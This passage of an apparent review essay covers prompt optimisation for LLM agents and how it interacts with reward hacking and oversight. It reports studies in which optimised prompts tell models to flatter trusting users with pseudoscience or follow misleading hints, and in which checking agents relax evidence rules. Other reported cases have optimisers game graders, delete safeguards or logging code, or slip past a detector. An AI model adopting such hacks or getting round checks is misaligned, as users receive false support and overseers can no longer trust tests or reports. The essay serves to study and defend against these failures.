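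*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST to a case much like the trusted summary. In a chain of agents estimating a probability, the later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the chain produced a confident estimate anyway. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the MAST classification to teams whose agents keep private information. Some MAST failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, don't arise in those teams, but new ones appear, such as an agent never discovering what another can do.

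These classifications show how teams of agents fail, but not whether optimisation makes the failures more common. Jang and Kim (2026) come closer to answering this in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*. They adapted systems to one subject with two optimisers, AFlow and AgentDropout, which removes connections from a fully connected group of agents, and then tested the systems on other subjects. An LLM judge sorted the errors in 100 runs into MAST's types, and 59% of the errors involved agents' roles or the connections between agents. In one run, an agent called the Validator ignored the work it had received and solved the problem from scratch.

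Final accuracy can hide a loss of distinct roles among agents. A system that AgentDropout had adapted to legal questions scored 41.8% on science questions, slightly above the 38.9% of a system adapted to science. But on a measure of whether its agents kept to distinct roles, its score on science was only 22% of its score on law. From this, So and colleagues conclude that the individual models were strong enough to answer without much teamwork. Their role measure only tests how similar texts are, so it's a crude guide to what the agents were doing. The tests also moved systems to subjects they weren't optimised for, and errors may be different on familiar ones.

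### When the optimiser can rewrite the checker

If an optimiser can edit both an agent and the agent that checks it, the score may rise because the checker objects less. There is little direct evidence of this, so the concern rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. The studies of Optimas, MASS and MASPOB judged success by final task scores, which don't show whether checking agents became more lenient. Shao and colleagues describe a related problem, in which an ensemble node could pick a harmful program over a harmless one, but that node was meant to choose among drafts, not check them.

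Customers at the shop dislike the checker's correct objections as well as its mistaken ones, so a lenient checker gets higher star ratings. MASS would similarly tend to leave the checker out of the workflow, because it is more likely to keep building blocks that raise the score. If the checker lowered ratings by 5% and another block raised them by 3%, then at the setting used in the paper, MASS would be about five times as likely to keep the other block.

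A better metric would help, but the checker's value would still depend on the replier. Suppose an auditor's grade rises by 1 whenever the checker catches a bad draft and falls by 0.05 whenever it objects to a good one. The checker catches 80% of bad drafts and objects to 20% of good ones. If 1% of drafts are bad, its average effect on the grade is

$$0.01 \times 0.8 \times 1 - 0.99 \times 0.2 \times 0.05 \approx -0.002$$

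An optimiser would be right to relax this checker, as long as the replier stays that reliable. If a later edit raises the share of bad drafts to 10%, the original checker would add about 0.07 to the grade, but the optimiser may already have stopped the checker from objecting.

Locking the checker's prompt would stop the optimiser from weakening it directly, but the optimiser could still find a replier prompt that produces bad drafts the checker misses.

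*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar incentive in an experiment with no prompt optimiser. Two agents did separate tasks and checked each other's work over ten rounds. The rules allowed an agent to accept the other's work only after reading its full log, but in the main setting the logs were too long to send. Each agent then received feedback on whether its verdict had matched the truth. If the other agent is right with probability $p$, accepting without evidence earns an average of $10p$ points and rejecting earns $10(1-p)$. The agents were right about 87% of the time, so accepting earned an average of about 8.7 points, while rejecting, as the rules required, earned about 1.3.

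With Qwen3.6-27B, both agents accepted work without the required evidence in 65% of rounds. They never did so in the first round, and many wrote notes to themselves relaxing the rule before they broke it. The experiment was unusually hard on honest checkers, because they had to reject work that was nearly always correct. But an optimiser that scored a checker only on whether its verdicts were right would also create an incentive to accept work without evidence, and that incentive would grow as the other agent improved.

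## Is a rewritten prompt easier to check than a retrained model?

Many of the agents in Luo and colleagues' experiment wrote themselves a note relaxing the evidence rule before they broke it, so anyone reading the notes could have anticipated the violation. Some researchers think this kind of record is the main safety advantage of optimising text instead of weights. A prompt optimiser records what it learns as text, so people can read it and delete what they don't want.

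A rewritten prompt is arguably easier to check because prompt optimisation doesn't change the model's weights. The whole difference between the old system and the new one is in the edited text, so a developer can compare the two versions line by line. Wahi notes that this makes some changes easy to spot, such as copied examples, instructions to use outside tools and a new output format. Retraining spreads what a model learns across billions of numbers, which developers can inspect but can hardly interpret.

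Agrawal and colleagues also stress that language is interpretable, but they argue that this lets a model learn more efficiently from text than from a bare score. That leaves open whether people can use the text to supervise the result.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested whether a rewritten prompt is easier to check than a retrained model in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. They use "legible learning" for any method that stores what it learns in a form people can read. They expect workflow code to have similar benefits, but they tested only system prompts.

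The usual way to catch reward hacking in a trained model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Biddulph and Carroll list several weaknesses of this approach. Some models answer without writing any reasoning, and a model can make a simple decision, such as whether to agree with a user, without putting it into words. The reasoning also covers only the current task, so a monitor can't read all the model's strategies in advance. Even if the monitor finds a hack, developers can't remove it by deleting a line of text.

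### Three exploitable rewards

Biddulph and Carroll built three settings in which the reward deliberately favours bad behaviour:

- In hinted multiple choice, the model answers questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Half the questions include a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward favours following the hint when there is one and answering correctly when there isn't.
- In targeted sycophancy, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas. Each user comes with "memories" of past conversations, which show whether that person checks an AI's advice or follows it blindly. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users only.
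- In word chains, the model links words through common phrases, such as ROCK, ROLL and DICE, and then has to criticise its own links. An LLM judge reads the criticism and may reject a link if the model admits a flaw, so the reward favours insisting that every link is good.

One post compared prompts optimised with GEPA to models trained by reinforcement learning, using systems that hacked at similar rates. The test was whether the optimised prompt described the hack, and whether the trained model's chain of thought mentioned it. In all three settings, prompts that caused frequent hacking described it "in a significant majority of cases", while the trained models mentioned it less consistently. The post gives no percentages, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

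One prompt from the sycophancy setting openly tells the model to search the user's memories for signs of trust or scepticism. If the user consults professionals or checks facts, the model should debunk the user's idea, but if the user follows AI advice without review, it should treat the idea as "objectively true" and support it with talk of hidden knowledge or advanced technology. The trained models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they didn't believe the user's delusion, but they very rarely mentioned treating trusting and sceptical users differently.

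The settings in this comparison favoured prompts. Biddulph and Carroll chose hacks that a model can carry out without written reasoning, because they expected the chain of thought to reveal least about them. They say that hacking in coding tasks usually takes some planning, which a monitor can often see. They also designed the rewards, so they knew what each hack would look like. A developer reading a prompt from an ordinary optimisation run would have to recognise an exploit that nobody had planned.

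*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) used GEPA on agents that had to choose actions without seeing a label for which cases were unsafe. The feedback to GEPA didn't include the label either, but the published prompts show that GEPA still found clues that predicted it, including rank. The researchers then tested the same prompts with the relationship between rank and label balanced or reversed. A written rule makes this kind of test much easier to design, because the reader can see which clue to reverse.

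### Deleting the hack

In the next step, which Biddulph and Carroll call prompt sanitisation, a language model removes the parts of the optimised prompt that describe the hack. In general, hacking and the proxy reward fell, and the true reward rose.

The fall in the proxy reward is to be expected, since some of that reward came from hacking. But a developer who watched only the metric would think the clean-up was a mistake. If the optimiser then ran again with the same reward, that reward would favour putting the hack back.

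In their sycophancy example, sanitisation removes the instructions for sorting users and supporting delusions. The remaining lines tell the model to say there is no scientific evidence for the idea, explain it through psychology, stress or fatigue, and recommend professional help. This works because the good advice and the hack are on separate lines. At the support desk, an instruction such as "look for grounds for an exception before refusing" would be harder to classify. It helps customers who deserve an exception as well as those who don't, so whoever cleans the prompt would have to decide how much of it to keep.

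A developer can also use the hack to work out how to repair the reward. If the prompt tells the model to follow hints, the developer can remove accidental hints from the training questions. In word chains, the developer could strip out the model's commentary before the judge reads the answer. These repairs would also protect any model trained on the same tasks later. Optimised prompts can reveal harmless incentives too. In the sycophancy setting, they often told the model to refer sceptical users to a mental-health professional, because the reward for those users included a criterion about suggesting that they talk to a human.

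Deleting a sentence from the prompt can sometimes stop a retrained model from hacking too. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models had to solve arithmetic problems in code and could cheat by changing the test file. During weight training, the researchers used inoculation prompting, which meant adding a sentence to the prompt that invited the model to exploit the loophole. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B both exploited it almost every time. When the researchers removed the sentence at test time, the hacking almost disappeared. So the advantage of text isn't absolute, but inoculation prompting requires the developer to know about the loophole before training starts, whereas GEPA can describe a loophole that it found during the search.

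### What the prompt leaves out

Biddulph and Carroll's starting point was that GEPA must state any strategy it learns in the prompt. It's true that the text causes the whole change in behaviour, because nothing else has changed. But text can cause behaviour without describing it, and sanitisation sometimes failed for this reason. The language model removed the main description of the hack and left phrases that still induced some of it:

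- Sample answers that demonstrated the hack, which the model could imitate without any instruction.
- In hinted multiple choice, the line "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". Some hints took the form of a fake script that appeared to grade the answer, and this line made the model copy the script's answer more often.
- In targeted sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

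Hacking was less frequent after the clean-up, but it hadn't stopped. Biddulph and Carroll think a person could probably notice the odd lines and work out whether they were hacks. That may be true of the jargon, but the line about a grading script is harder to spot because it looks like an ordinary description of the model's role. Only someone who knows what the hints look like would suspect it. It is safer to measure the hacking rate again after the clean-up, which requires a test for the hack as well as a person to read the prompt.

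The same thing could happen at the shop if a manager deleted "Resolve doubts in the customer's favour" from the replier's prompt but kept a sample reply that begins "Good news, your refund is on its way!" The replier might go on promising refunds because of the sample.

A prompt also needn't mention anything the model already does. In an early version of the word-chain setting, the instructions asked for a ruthlessly critical assessment of each phrase, but the model often wrote no criticism at all, even before optimisation. Because the model was already hacking, GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to hack. Biddulph and Carroll then told the model to list as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. Optimisation had to overcome that instruction, which made the hack visible in the prompt.

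Auditing a deployed system by reading its prompt has a serious limit. The edits record how the system has changed since optimisation began, but they don't show habits the model acquired in its original training. If an agent that replies to customers has always given in to angry ones, its prompt could show no sign of it.

An instruction can be easy to understand and still have unforeseen effects. Wahi points out that the same instruction can interact differently with different inputs, and that the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much behaviour will change. The maths prompt that GEPA filled with trivia about honey and the Nile was readable, but few people would have predicted how far accuracy would fall.

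Gradient-based optimisers such as GCG can produce unreadable prompts, random-looking strings of characters that steer a model. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and they don't expect one unless someone trains the optimiser model to write that way. Legibility could still decline less severely if a developer automatically rejected every candidate that openly described a hack and let the search continue. The remaining hacks would be the ones the filter didn't recognise, such as the line about the grading script, and selection would favour them whenever they raised the score. Biddulph and Carroll sanitised prompts after GEPA had optimised them, so their results don't show how legible prompts would stay if the filter ran during the search.

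### Reading a long prompt

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) used GEPA on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of software tasks, in two phases. The system prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first phase and to 195 in the second. A person can read 195 lines in a few minutes but needs much longer to judge them.

Most of the difficulty in checking a rewritten prompt is in its details. The first phase added a general checklist and three lessons about particular tasks, with exact file paths, error messages and step-by-step fixes. The second kept those lessons and added two more. One concerns RStan, a program for statistical sampling, and lists phrases such as "SAMPLING FOR MODEL" that the benchmark's checking program looks for in the output. An agent that runs RStan properly would presumably print these phrases anyway, so the lesson may just help it avoid hiding them. But an agent could print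 them without doing any sampling. A reviewer would need to know some statistics and how the checker works to tell whether the lesson is a useful reminder or the beginning of a hack.

It's also easier to judge the text in a prompt than to notice what is missing from it. Comparing the replier's old and new prompts would show that the injury rule was gone, but after a complete rewrite that would be one of dozens of changes.

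Biddulph and Carroll developed a method that shortens a prompt by removing the parts that don't contribute to the reward. On the sycophancy prompt, it removed most of the rules about bold type, greetings and paragraph structure, which made the procedure for sorting users much more obvious. The shortened prompt is a sensible aid to reading, but deploying it without further checks would be risky. A safety rule that the tests never exercise, such as the shop's injury rule, doesn't contribute to the reward either, so it would be among the first lines removed.

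A finished prompt doesn't show why each line is there. Liu, Xia and colleagues, who developed VISTA, describe GEPA's search as a black box because people can read the resulting prompt but can't easily follow how the search arrived at it. VISTA's log links each edit to the labelled hypothesis behind it, which should help a reviewer find the edits worth checking. But the labels are a model's guesses, and a better score doesn't prove a guess right. In the Web of Lies experiments, a false claim about the puzzles raised accuracy, so a log of that search would have recorded the claim as a success.

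### Does text search find fewer exploits?

In two of Biddulph and Carroll's three settings, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as a model trained with reinforcement learning. They suggest that some strategies are hard to express in words, and that making a few large edits, as GEPA does, may be a less effective way to search than making many small changes to the weights. The reward in these settings favoured hacking, so some of the shortfall may have arisen because the prompted model hacked less, or because it followed the same strategy less reliably.

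*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of search more directly by counting the loopholes each found. Its benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated sets of social rules. For 32 of them, the team took a real regulation whose loophole the authorities had later closed, and removed the fix. One is based on the "Texas two-step", in which a company moves its legal liabilities into a new company that then files for bankruptcy. The other 40 are 20 artificial cases and a fictional rewrite of each.

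The model reads the rules and the scoring criteria, then writes a plan. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini-3-flash, works out which actions the plan involves and simulates the outcome. When a plan exploits a loophole successfully, the system writes a new rule against it and adds that rule to the next prompt, so the model has to find a different one. The reward for a plan is

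$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if it breaks a rule added so far or is malformed} \\ 0.5 + q & \text{if it is valid but doesn't beat the best score so far} \\ 1 + q & \text{if it is valid and sets a new best score} \end{cases}$$

where $q$, between 0 and 1, is the plan's rank within its group.

The team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on this reward and compared it with three methods that left the weights alone. Best-of-N drew all its plans in one pass with no feedback. Iterative prompting showed the unchanged model the growing list of new rules. The third method was EvoPrompt, with its crossover and mutation. Each had the same number of attempts as reinforcement learning. These are the results on the 32 historical cases:

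| Method | Known loopholes found by the first strategy | Known loopholes found by all strategies | Strategies that matched a known loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative prompting | 31.9% | 42.8% | 79.3% |
| EvoPrompt | 43.4% | 53.4% | 78.7% |
| Best-of-N | 33.8% | 53.8% | 84.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.4% | 61.3% | 90.9% |

The matching seems fairly reliable, since the LLM judge agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. Reinforcement learning found 7.5 percentage points more of the known loopholes than best-of-N. Over 32 cases, that is equivalent to completely solving two or three more, and the table gives no margin of error. Iterative prompting did worse than best-of-N, so showing a model which loopholes had been closed, without retraining it, didn't help it find others.

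Liu, Mou and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning had the highest share of novel strategies in all three groups. On the artificial cases, for example, 34.2% of its strategies were novel, compared with 28.5% for iterative prompting. But they count a strategy as novel if it matches no known loophole, and their precision measure counts the same mismatch as an error, so the novel strategies may include both new loopholes and bad plans.

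The paper's most striking figure is a 25-fold gap in score between reinforcement learning and search without weight updates. It comes from one simulated case about social media engagement, and it compares reinforcement learning with only one rival method, iterative prompting, which found the fewest historical loopholes. Iterative prompting's best score was 720, so a 25-fold gap implies a score of about 18,000 for reinforcement learning. The simulation's scores have no obvious upper limit, so one plan that multiplies engagement can produce an enormous ratio while the number of loopholes found hardly changes. The training reward used only the ranking of these scores and whether a plan had set a new record. The 25-fold gap is therefore very weak evidence of how many more exploits reinforcement learning would find elsewhere.

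None of the three rival methods reads failed runs and writes a diagnosis as GEPA does, so GEPA might have done better or worse than they did. Together, the two studies give some reason to think that text search misses exploits that weight training would find, but the size of the difference is uncertain and may depend on the task.

Missing some exploits is an advantage if a system will run on the optimised prompt, but a drawback if a developer is using prompt optimisation to look for faults in a reward before training a model on it. Biddulph and Carroll partly overcame this drawback by giving GEPA sample rollouts from a "teacher", a model already trained by reinforcement learning on the same task. GEPA's prompts then earned more reward, even when the samples left out the teacher's reasoning. A developer could use this method to describe in words some of what a trained model has learned.

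Prompts recovered from a model's training still need a comparison with a case where there was nothing to learn, because an optimiser can produce fluent text without having identified anything the model learned. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which tries to describe in words what models learn from preference data, includes such a control. With random preferences, one run produced a long description of a Windows 10 computer and another produced an empty prompt.

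If an optimised prompt describes an exploit, and removing the description reduces reward hacking, the developer has good evidence of a fault in the reward and can repair it. A prompt that describes no exploit is much weaker evidence that the reward is sound. The search may have missed an exploit, or the model may have been using one from the start.

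## How can people keep the loop within bounds?

To control an optimisation loop, people need to be able to see what it changed, refuse a change, and undo it. Readable prompts help people see what changed, if someone has time to study them. But in most of the loops described so far, a rule compares scores and keeps the better-scoring version, so people can refuse changes only by how they set up that rule and the measurements it uses.

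Software can't completely take over the job of rejecting bad updates. An automated gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed update. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that, in the general case, no gate that always finishes can both reject every update that fails to improve the system and catch every available improvement. The proof uses self-referential updates that make any such gate err. It covers all possible programs, so a gate may still be reliable on a narrower question, such as whether a refund exceeded £100. But a gate for improvement in general will sometimes be wrong, and people have to choose which mistakes they prefer, since a gate that keeps out every bad update by rejecting everything also misses every improvement.

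### Better measurement

Improving the metric addresses the cause of reward hacking. In experiments by Lumer and colleagues, itemised feedback made the gains carry over, but it only helps the optimiser improve what the items cover. For example, if the list leaves out the refund policy, the shop's replier will just learn to please customers faster.

Several judges can correct one another if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose each of three judges wrongly passes 20% of bad replies, independently of the others. A majority vote then wrongly passes about 10%:

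$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 0.104$$

If all three judges make the same mistakes, the majority vote still passes 20%. Judges probably do share many faults, because they use the same rubric and come from models trained on similar text. Optimisation makes this worse. A phrase wins the vote only if it fools most of the judges, so the search tends to keep phrases that exploit the faults they share.

A judge from another company may share fewer of them, but the evidence is limited. Lumer and colleagues compared judges with one person's labels on 45 citations. The outside judge agreed with the person about relevance 91% of the time, compared with 78% for the original judge. Both agreed with the person 80% of the time on whether a source supported the claim. Two judges with equal accuracy could still be wrong about the same citations, in which case combining them would not help.

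Rewriting the rubric may not help much either. Over four rounds, Wahi gave a code-quality judge stricter definitions, score caps for known faults, and extra reasoning steps. The judge matched the reference ratings on 25 of 54 code directories before these changes and on 23 to 25 in the four rounds. The only improvement came from the change described earlier, which made the judge give its reasons before its score. With that change, it matched on just three more directories than at the start, in a single run.

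### Held-out tasks wear out

A held-out set gives an unbiased estimate only while nobody uses it to choose anything. Suppose the shop optimises its prompts, dislikes the held-out score, changes a setting and tries again. After ten attempts, it has picked the version that suits those particular tickets, and the held-out set has become another validation set. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise rules out using data that helped to select a candidate as an untouched confirmation sample.

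Damage can also build up inside the loop. A greedy gate accepts any candidate that scores higher than the current version. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes how noise and repeated use of the same validation tasks let worse updates through such a gate. Later rounds then start from the worse version.

Requiring a candidate to beat its parent on two runs instead of one reduces the chance of accepting it by luck. In a simulation in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026), a greedy gate, which requires only one win, accepted 24% to 41% of candidates that were no different from their parents. Requiring a second win reduced that to 6% to 17%. At the lower ends of those ranges, the chance of accepting at least one of ten useless edits falls from 94% to 46%. The stricter rule also rejects some good edits, and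 it kept only 55% to 94% of those that really solved two more tasks. It can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks, because the second run uses the same ones.

The shop can easily get fresh tasks because new tickets arrive every day. It could hold back one month's tickets for a single final test and then retire them, although this wouldn't fix the metric.

### Safety tests as conditions

A developer can make safety one term in an averaged metric or a condition that every candidate must meet. Suppose the shop has 50 policy tests and two candidate prompts. The average below weights stars at 80% and the policy tests at 20%.

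| Prompt | Stars | Policy tests passed | Weighted average | Passes at least 98%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.78 | 98% | 0.82 | Yes |
| A | 0.90 | 80% | 0.88 | No |
| B | 0.82 | 98% | 0.85 | Yes |

A has the higher average because its extra stars outweigh its nine additional policy failures, but the condition rules A out and leaves B. Weighting the policy tests above about 31% would also favour B here, but a bigger rise in stars could outweigh the failures again. Similar conditions used for the mental-health chatbot Ash blocked a prompt that had become much more sycophantic.

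How well a condition works depends on its tests. If a prompt must pass 98% of 50 tests, it can fail at most one. A prompt that breaks the policy in 5% of cases would meet that condition about 28% of the time, and if the search produced five such prompts, at least one would probably get through. The condition also can't protect the injury rule unless some of the tests involve injuries.

### When one safeguard hides the loss of another

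Suppose the thirty-day rule appears in both the replier's prompt and the checker's. If the optimiser deletes it from the replier's prompt, the checker still blocks late refunds and every policy test still passes. But the shop has lost its backup and will find out only when the checker fails.

Liu and Long (2026) tested how well different acceptance rules prevent this kind of loss in *Masked Erosion*. Their agent keeps notes of login details, and in some tasks the note for the relevant app contains another person's login. Four written safeguards require the agent to label each note with its owner, compare the login with the requester's own, check the account after logging in, and use only the requester's details. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either the labels or the comparison was enough to prevent nearly all misuse.

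In each of eight rounds, the experimenters proposed deleting one safeguard, and a gate accepted or rejected the deletion after comparing the old and new instructions on 40 tasks. At the end, they also tried the surviving instructions with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B. They ran six loops with each gate and counted a loop as unprotected if misuse exceeded 5% with the original model.

| The gate accepts a deletion if | Loops left unprotected | Misuse with the weaker model |
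|---|---|---|
| The agent solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 48% |
| It solves more, with no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 40% |
| It solves more and passes a 120-run harm test | 0 of 6 | 21% |
| It solves more and stays safe without any one remaining safeguard | 0 of 6 | 4% |
| The improvement is statistically significant | 0 of 6 | 0.4% |

The large harm test kept the agent safe with its original model but let the gate delete most of the backups. The weaker model relied mainly on the ownership labels, so it misused logins when those labels were gone.

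The significance test looks best here because deleting a safeguard brought almost no real improvement. It did much worse in a second environment, where an agent clearing up computer files had only three steps, which the safeguards used up. With DeepSeek, the agent solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and every task with none. Deleting safeguards therefore did improve task success, and 7 of 12 loops that used the significance test became unprotected. Larger batches made the problem worse because they let the test detect smaller gains. When one safeguard reduced success by 15 points, all six loops stayed protected with 20 tasks per batch, and all six lost their protection with 40.

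Two remedies worked in that environment. Locking the most important safeguard, which was to ask the owner before deleting a file, protected all six loops and lowered success by 5 points. Testing the agent with each safeguard removed in turn also protected every loop, but it kept more of the safeguards that reduce success, so success fell by 35 points.

So and colleagues also ran GEPA three times on the login tasks, with task success as the only score. GEPA kept every credential rule word for word, but in two runs it rewrote the notes template to tell the agent to log in with the stored details. The original model still followed the credential rules with these two prompts. The weaker model misused logins in 2 of 40 runs with one and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original prompt.

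The team planted most of the deletions in these experiments, so the results don't measure how often optimisers erode safeguards in practice. The weaker model could solve only about 5% of the ordinary login tasks, and the lost backups mattered much less with two stronger models. Of the 177 predictions the team registered in advance, 113 held and 49 failed, so the details call for some caution. Because the effect of losing backups varied between models, the shop should repeat its safety tests whenever it changes the model, even if the prompts stay the same.

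### Limits on edits

Smaller edits are easier to review and reverse. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) improves a single skill file in small steps. An optimiser model reads batches of successful and failed runs and proposes lines to add, delete or replace. SkillOpt applies at most four of these edits per step by default, and the limit falls to two as the search goes on. It keeps the result only if the score on separate validation tasks rises, and rejects ties. The optimiser model gets a list of rejected edits and the drop in score each one caused, and a log records every edit that SkillOpt applied or skipped.

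This keeps the files and their edit histories short enough for a person to review in full. In six runs with GPT-5.5, SkillOpt accepted one to four updates per run, and the finished files were 379 to 1,995 tokens long. Average accuracy over the six benchmarks rose from 58.8% without a skill file to 82.3% with one.

It is less clear that the edit limit caused the gains. Removing it lowered scores by 1.8 to 4.0 points on three benchmarks. But on one set of maths problems, the default setting scored 61.3% in that comparison and only 56.5% in another, which is below the 57.3% scored without a limit. Allowing sixteen edits per step also did at least as well as allowing four. The main component tests never removed the validation gate, so they don't measure how much it contributed.

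Limiting edits also doesn't limit behaviour, as Wahi points out. One accepted update accounted for a gain of 29 points on the maths benchmark. SkillOpt learned in its spreadsheet run to write fixed values into cells even when the user's request mentions formulas, because the grader checks only the values. Someone who asks for a formula may well want the sheet to update when the data change, so the edit may have made the agent worse for them even though it was small, readable and validated.

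The validation gate can't protect against harm that its score doesn't measure. Mao and colleagues tested SkillOpt and other methods with malicious tasks, and every method wrote some unsafe skills on every agent. Their own safeguard restricts repairs to a skill rather than the original edit. One model marks the dangerous parts of a new skill, and another may delete or narrow them but never add text. Retrieval of unsafe skills in later sessions fell from 35.3% without the safeguard to 8.7% with it. The safeguard also removed some steps that harmless tasks needed, so they built a second version that first replays a few harmless tasks to check that the repaired skill still works.

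Dividing a file into separate fields would let people reverse changes more precisely. *GraphSkillAA* (2026) argues that it is hard to test and revert a single field when an optimiser accepts or rejects whole documents. With separate fields, the shop could withdraw a bad line about exceptions and keep a good one about courier delays.

### Parts the optimiser cannot reach

Some things should be outside the optimiser's reach, especially the scorer, the logs, the permissions and the code that enforces the checker's verdict. Telling it to leave them alone is weak protection, as the Darwin Gödel Machine showed when it deleted logging code.

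*Harmony Harness* (2026) gives another reason to separate the scorer. In one set-up, the optimiser could read the grader's raw error messages, and the gate accepted any version that passed at least as many functional tests as its parent. The starting system had a combined score of 46.7 on 30 programming tasks. The search reported perfect scores, with every program working and every attack blocked, but the programs were not secure. The paper also warns that any system able to write to the files that score it could edit the grader, so the protection has to come from outside the code under optimisation.

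*Evo-Bench* (2026) is an example of this separation. Its optimiser may read validation results and the expected answers, but it can write only to its own workspace and to the system it is improving. Each test run uses a fixed copy of that system, in a fresh workspace without the answers. The held-out test begins only after the optimiser has finished, and the optimiser never receives the results. One model, MiniMax M3, still got round a detector meant to restrict what it retrieved, so such boundaries need testing too.

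The shop's payment software could refuse any refund above £100 that lacks a human signature. If the optimiser had no access to that software, no change it made to the prompts or workflow could remove the limit. Most rules are harder to enforce this way, because ordinary code can check an amount but not whether the replier was right to make an exception.

Locking text in a prompt is less secure. In one of So and colleagues' loops with locked safety text, the optimiser added a tip elsewhere that advised against "extra profile/account checks". The order of instructions can also matter. In tests without file tools, one of Wahi's agents kept trying to follow an instruction to read a file. Adding a new instruction below the old one fixed two of the four failing cases. Putting a version at the top and marking it as taking priority fixed all four. An optimiser could therefore weaken a locked rule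 by placing a more forceful instruction above it.

### PROCTOR

Wahi combined several of these safeguards in PROCTOR, a system for optimising prompts in contract review and similar work, after failures such as the copied answers and the judge's favourite vocabulary. It divides the work among four roles. The Orchestrator is the only one with tools. It runs the tests, stores the results and changes the prompt. The Critic diagnoses failures but may not suggest wording. The Optimizer drafts an edit but can't test or apply it. The Teacher, an LLM reviewer, can reject a draft but can't write one. One round works like this:

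1. The Orchestrator runs the current prompt and sends the failed training cases to the Critic.
2. The Optimizer uses the Critic's diagnosis to draft a patch.
3. Mechanical checks reject the patch if it adds more than one example, makes more than two edits to the instructions (five for an agreed restructuring), tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format.
4. The Teacher judges whether the patch is general, concise, well structured and possible to follow.
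5. The Orchestrator applies the patch and runs the training cases again.
6. If the pass rate has fallen, the Critic and Optimizer try to repair the patch. After three failed attempts, the Orchestrator restores the last good prompt.

In symbols, let $S$ be the current prompt and $p$ a patch. $M(p)$ is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check, $T(p)$ is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and $R$ is the pass rate on the training cases. PROCTOR applies the patch only if

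$$M(p) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ T(p) = 1$$

and keeps it only if

$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S)$$

where $S \oplus p$ is the prompt with the patch. The Teacher therefore can't rescue a patch that fails a mechanical check.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, an LLM judge helps to produce $R$ in most of Wahi's test sets, so a judge still strongly influences which patches are kept. The preamble of favoured terms would probably pass every mechanical check and raise the pass rate, leaving the Teacher as the only remaining safeguard. Second, the rule accepts ties, unlike SkillOpt's. It could keep a patch that deleted the shop's injury rule, because the pass rate would not change.

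**Frozen holdouts.** PROCTOR sets some cases aside at the start, and the models that diagnose, write and review patches never receive them. The Orchestrator reads only the overall held-out score, and raises a warning if the training score rises but the held-out score doesn't. Wahi's largest set had 19 held-out cases. One optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points in training and 10.5 on those cases, though 10.5 points is only two more cases. Other holdouts had four to eight cases, too few for a useful warning. If a patch fixed 10% of all cases, an eight-case holdout would have a 43% chance of containing none of them, and the warning would be false. PROCTOR skips the holdout for sets of fewer than 20 cases, which include seven of Wahi's ten sets.

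**Canary cases.** A canary is a test case that an agent can pass only by cheating. The shop could add a ticket about a late parcel whose recorded answer is "The parcel is under the blue chair." An agent that gives this answer must have obtained it improperly, so a perfect score is a warning sign. One canary can reveal many kinds of leak, including ones nobody has thought of. But it won't catch an agent that flatters the judge instead of copying answers, and an agent that copies selectively could avoid it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) measures reward hacking in a related way, by planting exploits in test environments so that ordinary code can record whether a model uses them.

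PROCTOR's checks recorded 13 rejections or reversals in about fifty rounds:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
| The patch told the agent to use files or commands | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the judge's rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed a case that no honest run can pass | 1 |

The Teacher had approved all six patches that lowered the pass rate, including one that cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%. This supports Wahi's view that an LLM reviewer can't predict how an edit will behave. But any optimiser that tests its candidates would have rejected those six. The two patches with too many examples followed the Optimizer's instructions, which allowed three examples where the check allowed one. The last two incidents in the table seem to come from early versions of the system. The three remaining rejections, all for file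 or command instructions, are therefore the best evidence that PROCTOR's extra checks stopped something an ordinary loop would have missed.

Wahi didn't run the same tasks with and without each safeguard, and left a comparison with another optimiser to a companion paper. The 13 events show that the checks sometimes acted, but not how many bad edits they missed or how many good ones they blocked.

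Wahi acknowledges several unsolved problems. The Teacher is an LLM judge reading text that another model wrote to pass its review. The Optimizer retains the Teacher's objections during retries, so its third draft may be better or may only match the Teacher's preferences more closely. The scan for file and command instructions detects only listed phrasings. Wahi also lists three failures with no mechanical remedy, including the judge prioritising the wrong things and requiring standard phrases.

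Other systems also rely on an LLM reviewer. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, a separate agent reads each program after scoring, and a program it flags as an exploit can't become a parent. This should stop exploits that the reviewer recognises from spreading, but a persuasive comment in the code could mislead that reviewer too.

### Human approval and its cost

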